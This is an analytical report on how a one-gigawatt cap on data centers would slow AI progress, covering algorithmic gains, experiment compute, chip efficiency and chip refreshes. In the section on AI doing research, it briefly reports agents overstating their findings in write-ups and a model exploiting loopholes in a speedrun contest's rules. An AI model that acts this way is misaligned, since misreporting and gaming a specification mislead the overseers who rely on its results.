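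The share of the gain that comes from scale-dependent changes varies less across estimates than the total does. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* summarizes an earlier version of the paper, which extrapolated to 2 × 10²³ FLOP and put the share at 91%. The same two changes account for most of the gain in every variant of the sensitivity test. The evidence that scale mattered a great deal is therefore fairly good, though the 3,360 figure is unreliable.

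*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses the earlier version's numbers to estimate how much algorithms would have improved without growth in compute. With the actual growth in compute, algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400-fold by 2025. It would have risen 155-fold if every training run had been held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The required compute would have halved about every 13 months instead of about every 7, a yearly gain of 1.9-fold instead of 3.3-fold. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to the Transformer, so the gain would be much smaller in a decade without a comparable invention.

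A 1 GW site can complete about 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, far more than a lab stuck at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so its owner would keep all the compute savings that scale-dependent methods already give at that size. The cap would stop those savings from growing, or slow their growth if better chips raised the site's compute. It could also keep the developer from discovering new methods that help only in runs too large for the site, but the developer would have no use for those methods while capped.

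Gains from algorithms may depend on scale more than the experiments suggest. Gundlach and colleagues assigned a constant twofold saving to mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the model is active for each piece of text. Forethought points to two other studies, one that put the saving at 7-fold for 10²² FLOP and one that put it at 20-fold for 10²⁰ FLOP. The two disagree about the size of the saving, but both found that it grows with compute rather than staying constant.

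There is much less evidence on post-training. Reasoning models learn partly by practicing on problems with checkable answers, and a model has to solve some of them before it can learn from its successes. Small models learn poorly this way and stop improving earlier, which suggests that the method's benefit depends on scale. But nobody has measured how much compute it saves across a range of scales.

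Some improvements seem to fade with scale. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters and tested several known improvements on each. They call an improvement compute-dependent if its benefit appears mainly at high compute, and compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale. They measure the benefit by dividing the compute the baseline needs by the compute the new method needs, so a value below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

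| Change | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalization, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The first two changes reduce the work or memory a model needs to relate different parts of a text. Neither produced a net saving in training, but they hurt the smaller model and nearly broke even in the larger one, which fits the idea of compute-dependence. The combination in the last row consists of advances that Sanderson and colleagues call compute-independent, yet its benefit almost halved when the model roughly doubled in size. Two model sizes are too few to establish either trend, but the results show how small experiments could lead a researcher to reject sparse attention and overrate the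 combination. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware limits would slow progress without stopping it, and the evidence supports at least that much.

### If experiments set the pace

A more pessimistic view of progress under a cap comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure capability by time horizon, a metric from the nonprofit evaluator METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would take, that it completes half the time. Their model has two equations:

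Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × R^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the accumulated algorithmic gain, so A × C is effective compute. R is the compute researchers use for experiments. The constant λ sets how much running more experiments helps, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The function F converts effective compute into time horizon.

If R grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments take constant shares of research compute. Since time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, F must be a power law. The growth rate of time horizons must then be proportional to that of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, time horizons do too.

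The paper applies this to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI systems that complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be 7 years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after compute growth slows.

The proportional result follows from assuming that experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. In this model, adding human or AI researchers does not speed up progress. An appendix adds human labor to the model, using an estimate that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%, but this small change accounts only for human staff.

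The paper also tests the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which has several sizes trained with much the same methods. Time horizon rose with training compute in a nearly straight line on a logarithmic plot, over about four orders of magnitude. The fit is decent, but it tests only F, the link from effective compute to time horizon. The link from experiments to better algorithms matters most for a cap, and two families with fixed algorithms can't test it. The historical trends can't either, because compute and research staff grew together.

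The simplest version of the paper's model does not fit later events well. The paper relied on time horizons doubling every 7 months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), a METR update from November 2026, reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Under the model, growth in training compute would have had to speed up by a similar factor, and nothing in the public estimates suggests that it did. Companies may have expanded their experiments faster than their training runs, which would partly reconcile the model with the faster doubling. Reasoning models and AI assistance with research are other plausible causes, and a proportional rule fitted to the years before 2025 could miss both.

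The second equation can still show what freezing all experiment compute might do. The estimate of λ/β for OpenAI is about 0.95, and λ would be 1 if doubling the experiments doubled the pace of discovery. With these values, if the annual algorithmic gain is 3-fold when the freeze begins, it falls to about 1.7-fold after one year and 1.3-fold after three. The accumulated gain over the three years would be about 4-fold, compared with 27-fold at the original rate. A smaller λ would make the slowdown more gradual. A facility cap, however, would not freeze all research compute.

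### How little compute many inventions needed

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025), who works at MIRI, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He read the original paper for each one and estimated the total FLOP of the experiments and the speed of the hardware they ran on. About half the innovations would still have been possible under a limit of 8 H100s, and about half under a limit on total compute equal to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2. A 1 GW cap would allow almost 100,000 times as much hardware as 8 H100s at a single site.

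Limits on total FLOP and limits on hardware would block different innovations. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no computation to develop, mostly because they do the same mathematics faster, so researchers could check them without training whole models. Some still required a lot of hardware. ZeRO, for example, which spreads a model's data over many chips, used negligible FLOP but ran on hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

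The Transformer itself easily fits within both limits. The training runs in the original paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, on a single machine with eight chips. At 40% utilization, one H100 could repeat them in a little over a day. Gundlach and colleagues identify the switch to the Transformer as the largest source of scale-dependent progress, so that progress came from a change that took little compute to find. The Transformer's advantage has kept growing with scale, but researchers could already see it in small runs.

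The main weakness of Barnett's catalog is that it counts innovations without measuring how much each contributed. The Transformer and RMSNorm, a simpler way to keep the numbers inside a network in a stable range, each count as one. Half of the innovations could therefore account for nearly all of the progress or very little of it. If a few changes produced most of the gain, whether those few would have survived a cap matters far more than how many innovations would have survived in total.

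The figures also understate how much compute the research used. Published papers leave out most failed experiments, and many leave out the later, larger runs that confirmed a method works at scale. Barnett had no access to innovations that companies keep secret, and he excluded post-training. But the researchers whose work is in the catalog had little reason to save compute. Under a strict limit, they would probably run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and leave their machines running longer. They might also look for methods that suit smaller training runs, the kind of progress that would weaken a cap fastest.

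Compute requirements have grown, however. Among innovations that needed more than negligible FLOP, total FLOP rose 2.5-fold a year, and hardware requirements across the catalog rose 2.1-fold a year. If those trends continued, the typical innovation of 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) says that leading labs now call experiments with dozens or hundreds of H100s small, and that experiments of this size may well be large enough to reveal scale-dependent benefits. For this reason, Josephson, one of Sanderson's coauthors, expects hardware limits to hinder the biggest discoveries.

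That argument is much stronger for a limit of 100 H100s than for a limit of one gigawatt. The 1,000 H100s in Barnett's projection would draw about 1.3 MW with their supporting equipment, so a 1 GW site could run about 770 experiments of that size at once. One 100-day run using the whole site would use as much compute as 2,700 such experiments. Even if hardware requirements kept growing 2.1-fold a year after 2028, the typical innovation would not need a whole gigawatt of H100s until about 2037.

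### Experiments outside the largest site

A cap on the size or power of each data center would still let total research compute grow. Experiments made up most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and Whitfill and colleagues assume in one version of their forecast that training takes only a tenth of research compute. A company could reserve its largest site for training and run experiments elsewhere. Most experiments don't depend on one another while they run, so the sites would need little more than an ordinary connection to share code and results.

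Under their equations, with λ/β at 0.95, if a cap stopped the growth of training compute but experiment compute kept growing at its old rate, time horizons would still grow about half as fast as before. Almost all of that growth would come from better algorithms. Freezing both kinds of compute would eventually bring growth in the model close to zero. A 1 GW limit on each site would therefore have quite different effects from a 1 GW limit on each company's total computing, even if a treaty described them in similar words.

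Developers might still need some experiments close to the size of the final run, because small tests can miss problems that appear only at scale. Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on compute could make scale-dependent improvements harder to discover as well as less useful. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that this constraint is severe. Over the previous decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer experiments near frontier size, but algorithmic progress did not slow down.

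A lasting cap would probably make full-scale experiments more common. If the largest permitted run stays the same size while companies keep adding sites, they can run more trials at that size. A company with ten sites at the limit could test several methods at full scale before choosing one. That would be expensive, but the company could use only methods that work at the cap, and it would have more chances to find them than it has today.

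Developers can also prepare training data at smaller sites, though the benefit of better data may depend on the scale of training. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the data improved training at low compute but harmed it at high enough compute. If that holds more widely, careful filtering would remain useful for training runs of a fixed size.

The earlier slow case assumed a 2-fold yearly gain, which is close to Forethought's 1.9-fold estimate for fixed compute. That rate would be reasonable if the cap also restricted total research compute, or if a long period passed without a major new design. If the cap limited only single sites, the evidence gives little reason to assume a yearly gain below 3-fold.

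### When AI systems do the research

AI systems could speed up algorithmic progress by doing more of the research. Anthropic estimates in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work but did none of the measured tasks entirely on its own.

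The estimate covers about 15,000 tasks sampled from Anthropic's internal records. One Claude model studied how the company carries out each task, and another assigned the rating. Anthropic therefore used its own product to grade that product's contribution, although the rise since February is too steep for a modest bias to explain. A larger problem is that the share of tasks an AI leads is a poor measure of research speed. Engineers may hand a quarter of their tasks to AI and still spend most of the week waiting for experiments to finish.

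According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's risk report from the same month found that AI help had made the company's internal research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast. Doubling the speed of algorithmic progress would square the yearly gain, from 3-fold to 9-fold. Even a 1.5-fold speedup would raise it to about 5-fold, which could cancel much of the slowdown from limited compute.

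A test by Epoch AI gave much weaker results. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents' models had never seen the published method. The best attempt, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's improvement after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The agents also overstated their findings in their write-ups.

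This is a single test against a single method, and it is demanding, since most human research projects would also fail to match a successful published paper. But it measures whether a model can choose a good research question and carry the project through, which Anthropic's index largely misses. A model can do a lot of programming and data preparation without that ability. Judgment also shows signs of improving. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test at difficult points in real research sessions, where Claude's choice of the next step matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

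Models already do better when the goal is narrow and easy to score. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Claude Fable 5 set the best result in a contest to train a small image classifier as quickly as possible on one chip, though it also exploited loopholes in the rules. Work like this could be done almost anywhere, at sites far too small for outsiders to detect.

Whether a growing supply of AI researchers could replace missing compute depends on how well one input substitutes for the other. Forethought examines this with a standard formula from economics:

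Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of algorithmic progress, K is compute, L is research labor, and α is the weight on compute. The parameter ρ determines how easily labor can replace compute. When ρ is negative and compute is fixed, even unlimited labor can raise the speed only to a ceiling. With equal weights on compute and labor, that ceiling is about 6 times the starting speed if ρ is −0.4 and 32 times if ρ is −0.2. The −0.4 value comes from estimates for US manufacturing. The Forethought note gives −0.2 to 0 as the probable range for AI research.

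One reason for the higher value is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. AI researchers could also design better experiments and stop bad ones early, in ways with no close parallel in a factory. These arguments are sensible, but they show only that the manufacturing figure is a poor guide. The note estimates a 10 to 40% chance that effective compute would rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware, so by that estimate a lack of compute, or something else, would more likely than not prevent such a rise.

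At ρ = 0 there is no ceiling, and Whitfill and colleagues use this form when they add labor. Under their parameters, if experiment compute stayed fixed, staff growth of 1.6-fold a year would sustain an algorithmic gain of about 1.35-fold a year. If AI systems increased the effective research workforce tenfold every year, the gain would be about 4.3-fold a year, close to the middle rate that later sections use. A tenfold yearly increase is far more than Anthropic's reported speedup implies today. But under a facility cap, companies would not have to rely on labor alone, because they could keep adding experiment compute at other sites.

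## How much more computation each watt delivers

Better chips would loosen a power cap even if algorithms stopped improving. The useful computation a data center gets from each watt is the product of three factors:

useful FLOP/s per watt = chip's peak FLOP/s per watt × chips' share of site power × utilization

Designers can probably keep raising the first factor for more than a decade. The other two are fractions that can't exceed 100%. Both are now around 40%, so better cooling and more efficient servers and software can raise them only by a limited amount.

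### What the published rates measure

The most quoted growth rate, 40% a year, is for single chips. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) covers the leading graphics processors (GPUs), such as NVIDIA's H100, and TPUs, Google's AI chips. It lists the H100 at 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s per watt at 16-bit precision. That is almost twice the 7.7 × 10¹¹ for an H100 with its server, because the higher figure counts only the chip's own power.

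Some of Epoch's other figures suggest a slower rate. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, repeats the 40% figure but also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, or 29% a year. It rates NVIDIA's 2024 B200 as about three times as efficient as the 2020 A100, a gain of 32% a year. An earlier Epoch AI study found that efficiency doubled every 2.7 years for GPUs in general and every 3.0 years, or 26% a year, for those used in machine learning.

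*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) estimates that computation per watt for whole AI supercomputers grew 1.34-fold a year (90% confidence interval 1.25 to 1.43). It covers 57 systems that opened between 2019 and March 2025 and ranked among the world's ten fastest at the time, and it divides each system's peak 16-bit speed by its peak power, including cooling. The result is consistent with the 40% a year for chips but is not independent evidence for it, because the paper calculates power for about 85% of the systems in its dataset from the number and type of chips, with the same allowance for other hardware each time. Among company-owned systems, which matter most for a cap, the rate was only 1.27-fold a year.

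The higher figure of 1.6-fold usually refers to speed per chip, not per watt. Pilz and colleagues found that rate in the leading supercomputers, and Epoch AI reports the same rate for AI chips since 2015. But newer chips also draw more power. The power of the leading supercomputers grew 1.95-fold a year while their chip count grew 1.6-fold, so power per chip must have grown about 1.2-fold. Dividing 1.6 by 1.2 gives growth in speed per watt of about 1.3-fold, which resolves most of the disagreement.

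The chipmaker AMD aims to make its racks 20 times as efficient in 2030 as in 2024, which works out to a similar rate of 1.65-fold a year. It estimates that it had achieved a fourfold gain by mid-2026. AMD says this is more than double the historical trend. But the estimate is based partly on modeling and covers only one company's products, so it is weak evidence that the whole industry has sped up.

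### Transistors, circuits and number formats

Part of the gain in chip efficiency comes from manufacturing. Smaller transistors take less energy to switch, and more of them fit on a chip. NVIDIA's newest AI chip, Rubin, has 336 billion transistors on two joined pieces of silicon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*.

Specialized circuits called tensor cores, which NVIDIA introduced in 2017, have also helped. They multiply small blocks of numbers in one step. In Epoch AI's hardware data, the V100, the first chip with tensor cores, performs 31 trillion 16-bit operations per second without them and about 120 trillion with them. The later A100 has the same four-to-one ratio, so the gain was a one-time jump. Growth rates that start before 2017, including the 1.6-fold rate since 2015, may include this jump.

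The remaining source is the number format, which sets how many binary digits, or bits, the chip uses for each number. A 16-bit number can take about 65,000 values, an 8-bit number 256, and a 4-bit number 16. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory traffic, so halving the bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. Shorter numbers also increase rounding error, which can spoil a long training run if it accumulates, so developers keep the most sensitive steps in longer formats.

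AI developers mostly trained with 32-bit numbers until the late 2010s and then moved to 16-bit. By 2025, Pilz and colleagues saw signs of a move to 8-bit, though companies seldom disclose which format they use. Developers have used 4-bit numbers mainly for running finished models, but NVIDIA now publishes a 4-bit training speed for Rubin, so it evidently expects some customers to train in 4-bit.

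### Recent chips at equal precision

Manufacturers' headline speeds often mix number formats, as well as dense and sparse figures. A sparse figure applies only when the chip can skip many multiplications because some of the numbers are zero, and developers can rarely exploit this in training. Rubin's headline speed of 50 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per second is sparse. Tom's Hardware describes it as five times the speed of Blackwell, the previous generation, but the Blackwell figure in that comparison is dense. The gain is 2.5-fold if both figures are sparse and 3.5-fold if both are dense.

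The table below uses dense speeds only. For the GB200, the Blackwell chip in its large racks, NVIDIA gives 8-bit and 16-bit speeds with sparsity. Halving them gives the dense speeds that the research firm SemiAnalysis lists. The Rubin speeds come from NVIDIA's specifications, and those for Google's TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 come from Epoch AI.

The power figures are less certain. NVIDIA's *Hardware*, a guide to the GB200 rack, gives about 120 kW for 72 chips, while the server maker Supermicro gives 125 to 135 kW. For Rubin, the online wiki AgentWiki lists 1.8 to 2.3 kW for the chip alone, depending on the power setting. The table multiplies this by 1.53, Epoch AI's ratio of server power to chip power for the GB200. The upper end of Rubin's efficiency range is probably too high, because the lower power setting likely slows the chip.

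| Chip | Year | 16-bit speed (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) | 8-bit speed (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) | 4-bit speed (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) | Power with server | 16-bit efficiency (10¹² FLOP/s per watt) | 8-bit efficiency (10¹² FLOP/s per watt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 2022 | 0.99 | 1.98 | no gain over 8-bit | 1.3 kW | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| NVIDIA GB200 | 2024 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 1.7–1.9 kW | 1.3–1.5 | 2.7–3.0 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 2026 | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 2.8–3.5 kW (estimate) | 1.1–1.5 | 5.0–6.4 |
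| Google TPU v6e | 2024 | 0.92 | — | — | — | — | — |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 2024 | 0.67 | — | — | — | — | — |

At 16-bit precision, Rubin is probably no more efficient than the GB200. NVIDIA put most of the improvement into shorter formats, so Rubin is more than four times as fast at 8-bit as at 16-bit, whereas earlier chips were twice as fast at 8-bit. Likewise, by NVIDIA's specifications, the GB300, a 2025 revision of Blackwell, is 50% faster than the GB200 at dense 4-bit but the same speed at 8-bit and 16-bit.

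The choice of format therefore changes the apparent rate of progress a great deal. These are the gains over the four years from the H100 to Rubin:

| Comparison | Total gain | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both chips at 16-bit | 1.5–1.9 | 1.10–1.17 |
| Both chips at 8-bit | 3.2–4.1 | 1.34–1.42 |
| H100 at 16-bit, Rubin at 8-bit | 6.4–8.2 | 1.6–1.7 |
| H100 at 16-bit, Rubin at 4-bit | 13–16 | 1.9–2.0 |

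The 8-bit comparison is the most relevant for developers who already train at that precision, and it agrees well with the long-run trends of 34 to 40%. The two rows that change format are accurate for a developer who makes the switch, but a developer can switch from 16-bit to 8-bit only once. Pilz and colleagues found a similar pattern in supercomputers, where efficiency grew 1.51-fold a year using the fastest format each system supported, compared with 1.34-fold at 16-bit.

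Moving from 8-bit to 4-bit training would double Rubin's speed again, equal to about two years of progress at 40% a year. After that, Epoch AI sees little or no room for shorter formats. It is therefore reasonable to assume that computation per watt at a capped site will grow 1.4-fold a year, or 1.27-fold in a slow case, with one extra doubling if 4-bit training works at large scale. At 1.4-fold a year, better chips alone would close a tenfold gap between a cap and a target in just under seven years. Better software, improving fivefold a year, would close it in 17 months.

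Even so, a gigawatt of the newest chips would do about three times as much 8-bit arithmetic as a gigawatt of H100s. A gigawatt of IT power would run about 250,000 to 320,000 Rubin chips, allowing another 14% for network switches and other shared equipment. At 40% utilization, they would complete 1.5 to 1.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP of 8-bit arithmetic in 100 days, close to the 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP that *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* forecasts for a frontier training run in 2028.

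NVIDIA's planning figures imply even more computation per watt. The company plans for 40,000 Rubin chips in a 100 MW site, or 2.5 kW per chip including all supporting equipment. That is barely more than the chip alone would draw at its highest listed setting, so the design presumably keeps the chips below that level. An owner who limits each chip's power this way could install more chips under a power cap, and an inspector who estimated the number of chips from their maximum power would undercount them.

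Google's and Amazon's chips are harder to compare per watt. Pilz and colleagues could not find a rated power for one of Google's recent TPUs. Amazon began shipping Trainium3 in 2026, but Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* quotes only the company's claims about computation per dollar. Whole sites allow a rough comparison. New Carlisle, which uses Trainium chips, needs about 1.3 kW of IT power per H100-equivalent, no better than an H100 with its server. Colossus 2 needs about 0.86 kW, close to the 0.84 kW expected for a site full of GB200s. A cap in megawatts would therefore restrict some developers more than others, depending on which chips they use.

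### Power that never reaches the processors

Epoch AI estimates that GPUs use about 40% of a frontier AI data center's power at peak. Cooling and electrical losses take about 29%, other server components 22%, and network switches and other shared equipment 9%. The site needs 2.44 watts for every watt that reaches a GPU (1.53 for the server × 1.14 for shared equipment × 1.4 for cooling and losses). These figures rely largely on NVIDIA's reference designs for the GB200, so real sites will differ.

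If owners could eliminate all overhead, a site under a cap on total facility power could run 2.44 times as many GPUs, a gain equal to less than three years of chip progress at 40% a year. This is impossible in practice, because GPUs need processors to feed them data and a network to connect them. Under a cap on IT power, savings in cooling would not help, and eliminating the remaining overhead would allow 1.74 times as many GPUs, equal to about 20 months of chip progress. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* cites an International Energy Agency estimate that GPUs use 50 to 60% of the energy in the largest data centers. By that estimate, a site under a cap on total facility power would gain less than a factor of 2.44.

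Owners have already made many of the available savings in non-IT power. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the average ratio of total facility power to IT power in AI data centers fell from 1.22 in 2019 to 1.10 in 2025, an improvement of less than 2% a year. NVIDIA gives about 1.25 for its liquid-cooled Blackwell systems. Epoch's figure of 1.4 is higher because it applies at peak load, which determines how much capacity the owner has to build. Mytton argues that the big historical savings came from moving computers out of inefficient company server rooms, and AI labs started in modern data centers.

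Server design has improved somewhat faster. The ratio of server power to chip power fell from 1.82 for the H100 to 1.53 for the GB200, which by itself gives a site about 19% more computation per watt. Another improvement of that size would equal about six months of chip progress.

Raising utilization from 40% to 100% would multiply computation by 2.5, but even 40% is getting harder to maintain because chips' computing speed is rising faster than their memory bandwidth. From the H100 to Rubin, 8-bit computing speed rose almost ninefold, while memory bandwidth rose less than sixfold. If a model's calculations need a lot of data from memory, a larger share of Rubin's speed will go unused than of the H100's.

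Faster links between chips can improve utilization. NVIDIA's racks connect 72 chips so closely that they can work almost as one, and the company projects that a cluster of GB200s will train a large model four times as fast as an equal number of H100s. At equal precision, the chips are only 2.5 times as fast. Better utilization could explain the rest, but so could a shorter number format in the GB200 run, and NVIDIA does not specify the format in its footnote to the projection. NVIDIA also advertises a 25-fold gain in energy efficiency for the GB200, but that figure is for answering users under a strict limit on delay, so it has little bearing on training.

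### How much further chips can improve

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, cites an Epoch AI estimate that chips of the current kind could become about 200 times as efficient. If efficiency improves 40% a year, it would rise by a factor of 1.8 between the note's publication in March 2025 and the end of 2026. The remaining factor of about 110 would take another 14 years, until about 2040. At 34% a year, the improvement would continue until about 2043.

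Different technology could go much further. Under Landauer's principle, a computer must release a minimum amount of heat each time it erases a bit, which allows at most about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers to get one 8-bit result discards 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. That puts the limit at 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Forethought estimates that today's chips reach about 10¹³, which leaves a factor of about 3 million. Its estimate for today's chips is close to a GB200's 4-bit performance, excluding the power used by the rest of the server. At 8-bit, the precision used to calculate the limit, the chip performs about 4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, so the room for improvement is somewhat larger.

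Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle exceed this limit, though nobody has built a practical AI chip that way. Economic or engineering problems could stop progress long before it reaches the physical limit. But if the present trend continues to 2040, a site with the same power could do about 100 times as much computation as it does today, not counting improvements in algorithms.

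## New chips in existing buildings

Better chips raise the capacity of a capped site only once the owner installs them in place of the old ones, which is called a chip refresh. A refresh needs no new site and need not use more power, so the site's capacity can rise with the yearly gain in computation per watt, after some delay.

### What a refresh involves

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee has replaced a supercomputer in the same room twice, with very different amounts of building work. In 2012 it converted Jaguar into Titan. Technicians gutted Jaguar's 200 cabinets and filled them with new circuit boards, according to HPCwire's *Titan Sets High Water Mark for GPU Supercomputing* (2012). Titan was ten times as fast in the same space, and Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *ORNL Debuts Titan Supercomputer* (2012) describes it as using "only marginally more electricity". This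 is the documented case closest to a refresh at constant power. An AI site today could not expect a tenfold gain, because much of Titan's speedup came from adding GPUs to a machine that had none.

Frontier, which replaced Titan, needed about 30 MW at peak, compared with about 10 MW for Titan. Technicians took about a month to remove 430,000 pounds of Titan's parts. Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Building an Exascale Class Data Center* (2020) describes how workers then stripped out the room's pipes, wiring and floor. They built a 28 MW electrical room where the managers' offices had been and put the cooling plant in the building next door, which needed new foundations. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Oak Ridge upgrades data center*, Frontier's cabinets weigh 8,000 pounds each, compared with 2,500 for those of Summit, another Oak Ridge machine, so the floor had to be stronger.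 A project of this size normally takes about two years, but the laboratory planned to finish in less than 18 months.

AI data centers run into the same problems with wiring, cooling and weight. An NVIDIA GB200 rack draws about 120 kW. Traditional data centers allowed for 5 to 10 kW per rack, according to *Retrofit and Modernization Strategies*, a guide from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers. So even if the site's total power stays the same, electricians have to deliver it to far fewer racks, and plumbers have to pipe coolant directly to the chips. A full liquid-cooled rack can weigh more than 1,800 kg, which some raised floors cannot hold.

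Some buildings can take new chips with much less work. IREN (2026), a Bitcoin mining company that now also rents out AI chips, ordered more than 50,000 NVIDIA B300s for its existing air-cooled data centers in British Columbia and Texas. Converge Digest reports that IREN plans to move mining chips from another British Columbia site to other locations as it fills that site with GPUs. The GPUs there replace mining chips, which turns a building that was useless for AI into an AI data center.

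Other cases that look like refreshes are partly or wholly expansions. Japan's national AI supercomputer, ABCI, got 6,128 H200 chips in 2024 in the building it had occupied since 2018. That made it 7 to 13 times as fast, but the operator also upgraded the building's power and cooling (Takano, Takizawa and colleagues, *ABCI 3.0*, 2024). The owner of Colossus 1, a converted factory in Memphis, installed 30,000 B200 chips in July 2025 without removing the older ones. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) estimates that this added 76,000 H100-equivalents and 62 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) projects that computing capacity at a Google site in Omaha will grow to 4.5 times its level by late 2028, with 1.7 times the power.

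If the building already has suitable power and cooling, replacing the chips probably takes two to six months. For new buildings, Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, to cover the interior work, racks and network. In the fastest known case, Colossus 1, training began 19 days after the first rack arrived, according to NVIDIA figures that Lockwood collected. When chips are being replaced, removing the old machines adds perhaps a month.

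### One gigawatt, refreshed twice

The table estimates how much compute successive chip refreshes could provide at a constant 1 GW of IT power, by scaling three AI sites to that size and assuming 40% utilization. Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100s and 139 MW in September 2024. Colossus 2, which uses B200s and B300s, has about 1.11 million H100-equivalents and 946 MW. Epoch AI projects that Meta's Hyperion will have 3.7 million H100-equivalents and 1,632 MW in 2028.

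| Hardware | Model for the estimate | H100-equivalents | Peak 8-bit FLOP/s | Training compute in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2024 | Colossus 1 | 720,000 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 4.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| First refresh, 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.18 million | 2.3 × 10²¹ | 8.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Second refresh, 2028 | Hyperion | 2.27 million | 4.5 × 10²¹ | 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

The first refresh multiplies the site's computing capacity by 1.6 and the second by 1.9, for a total of about 3.2. Over the three years and four months between the first and last rows, that is growth of 41% a year, almost exactly the long-run trend for chips. The last row is the least reliable because Hyperion is unfinished, its final mix of chips could change, and Epoch published the two projections some months apart.

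Each refresh also takes time away from training. If the owner shut the whole site for 150 days for the first refresh, the new chips would need about eight months to make up the lost computation. Refreshing one hall at a time would lose just as much computation in total, but the rest of the site could keep training.

### Why owners often keep old chips

Putting new chips in an existing building saves less than half the cost of a new data center, because the chips cost more than the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the cost of a data center at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for construction, land and utilities. Epoch uses the same figures for every chip generation because the cost of AI chips per watt has barely changed.

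At those prices, the first refresh in the example adds about 460,000 H100-equivalents for $26 billion, or $57,000 each. Building a second 1 GW site with the same new chips adds 1.18 million for $38 billion, or $32,000 each, and the old site keeps running. Selling the old chips or moving them elsewhere would narrow the cost gap, but an owner who can get land and power will usually get more compute per dollar by building a new site. This helps explain why Colossus 1 kept its H100s.

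A facility cap would change this calculation for the site where a developer trains its largest model. That site couldn't grow, so new chips would be the only way to add much computing capacity there. The calculation would stay the same for most other sites, because the owner could still open another one. Operators who run short of power already replace older machines. *Hyperion* (2026) describes a university cluster, unrelated to Meta's site of the same name, that retired its less efficient machines to free their power and network connections for newer ones.

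Cloud companies keep chips in service for a long time. Google and Microsoft stopped renting out three older NVIDIA models about seven, eight and nine years after launch, and Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, notes that none were retired because they had stopped working. CoreWeave has signed contracts running into 2029 for A100s, which date from 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*.

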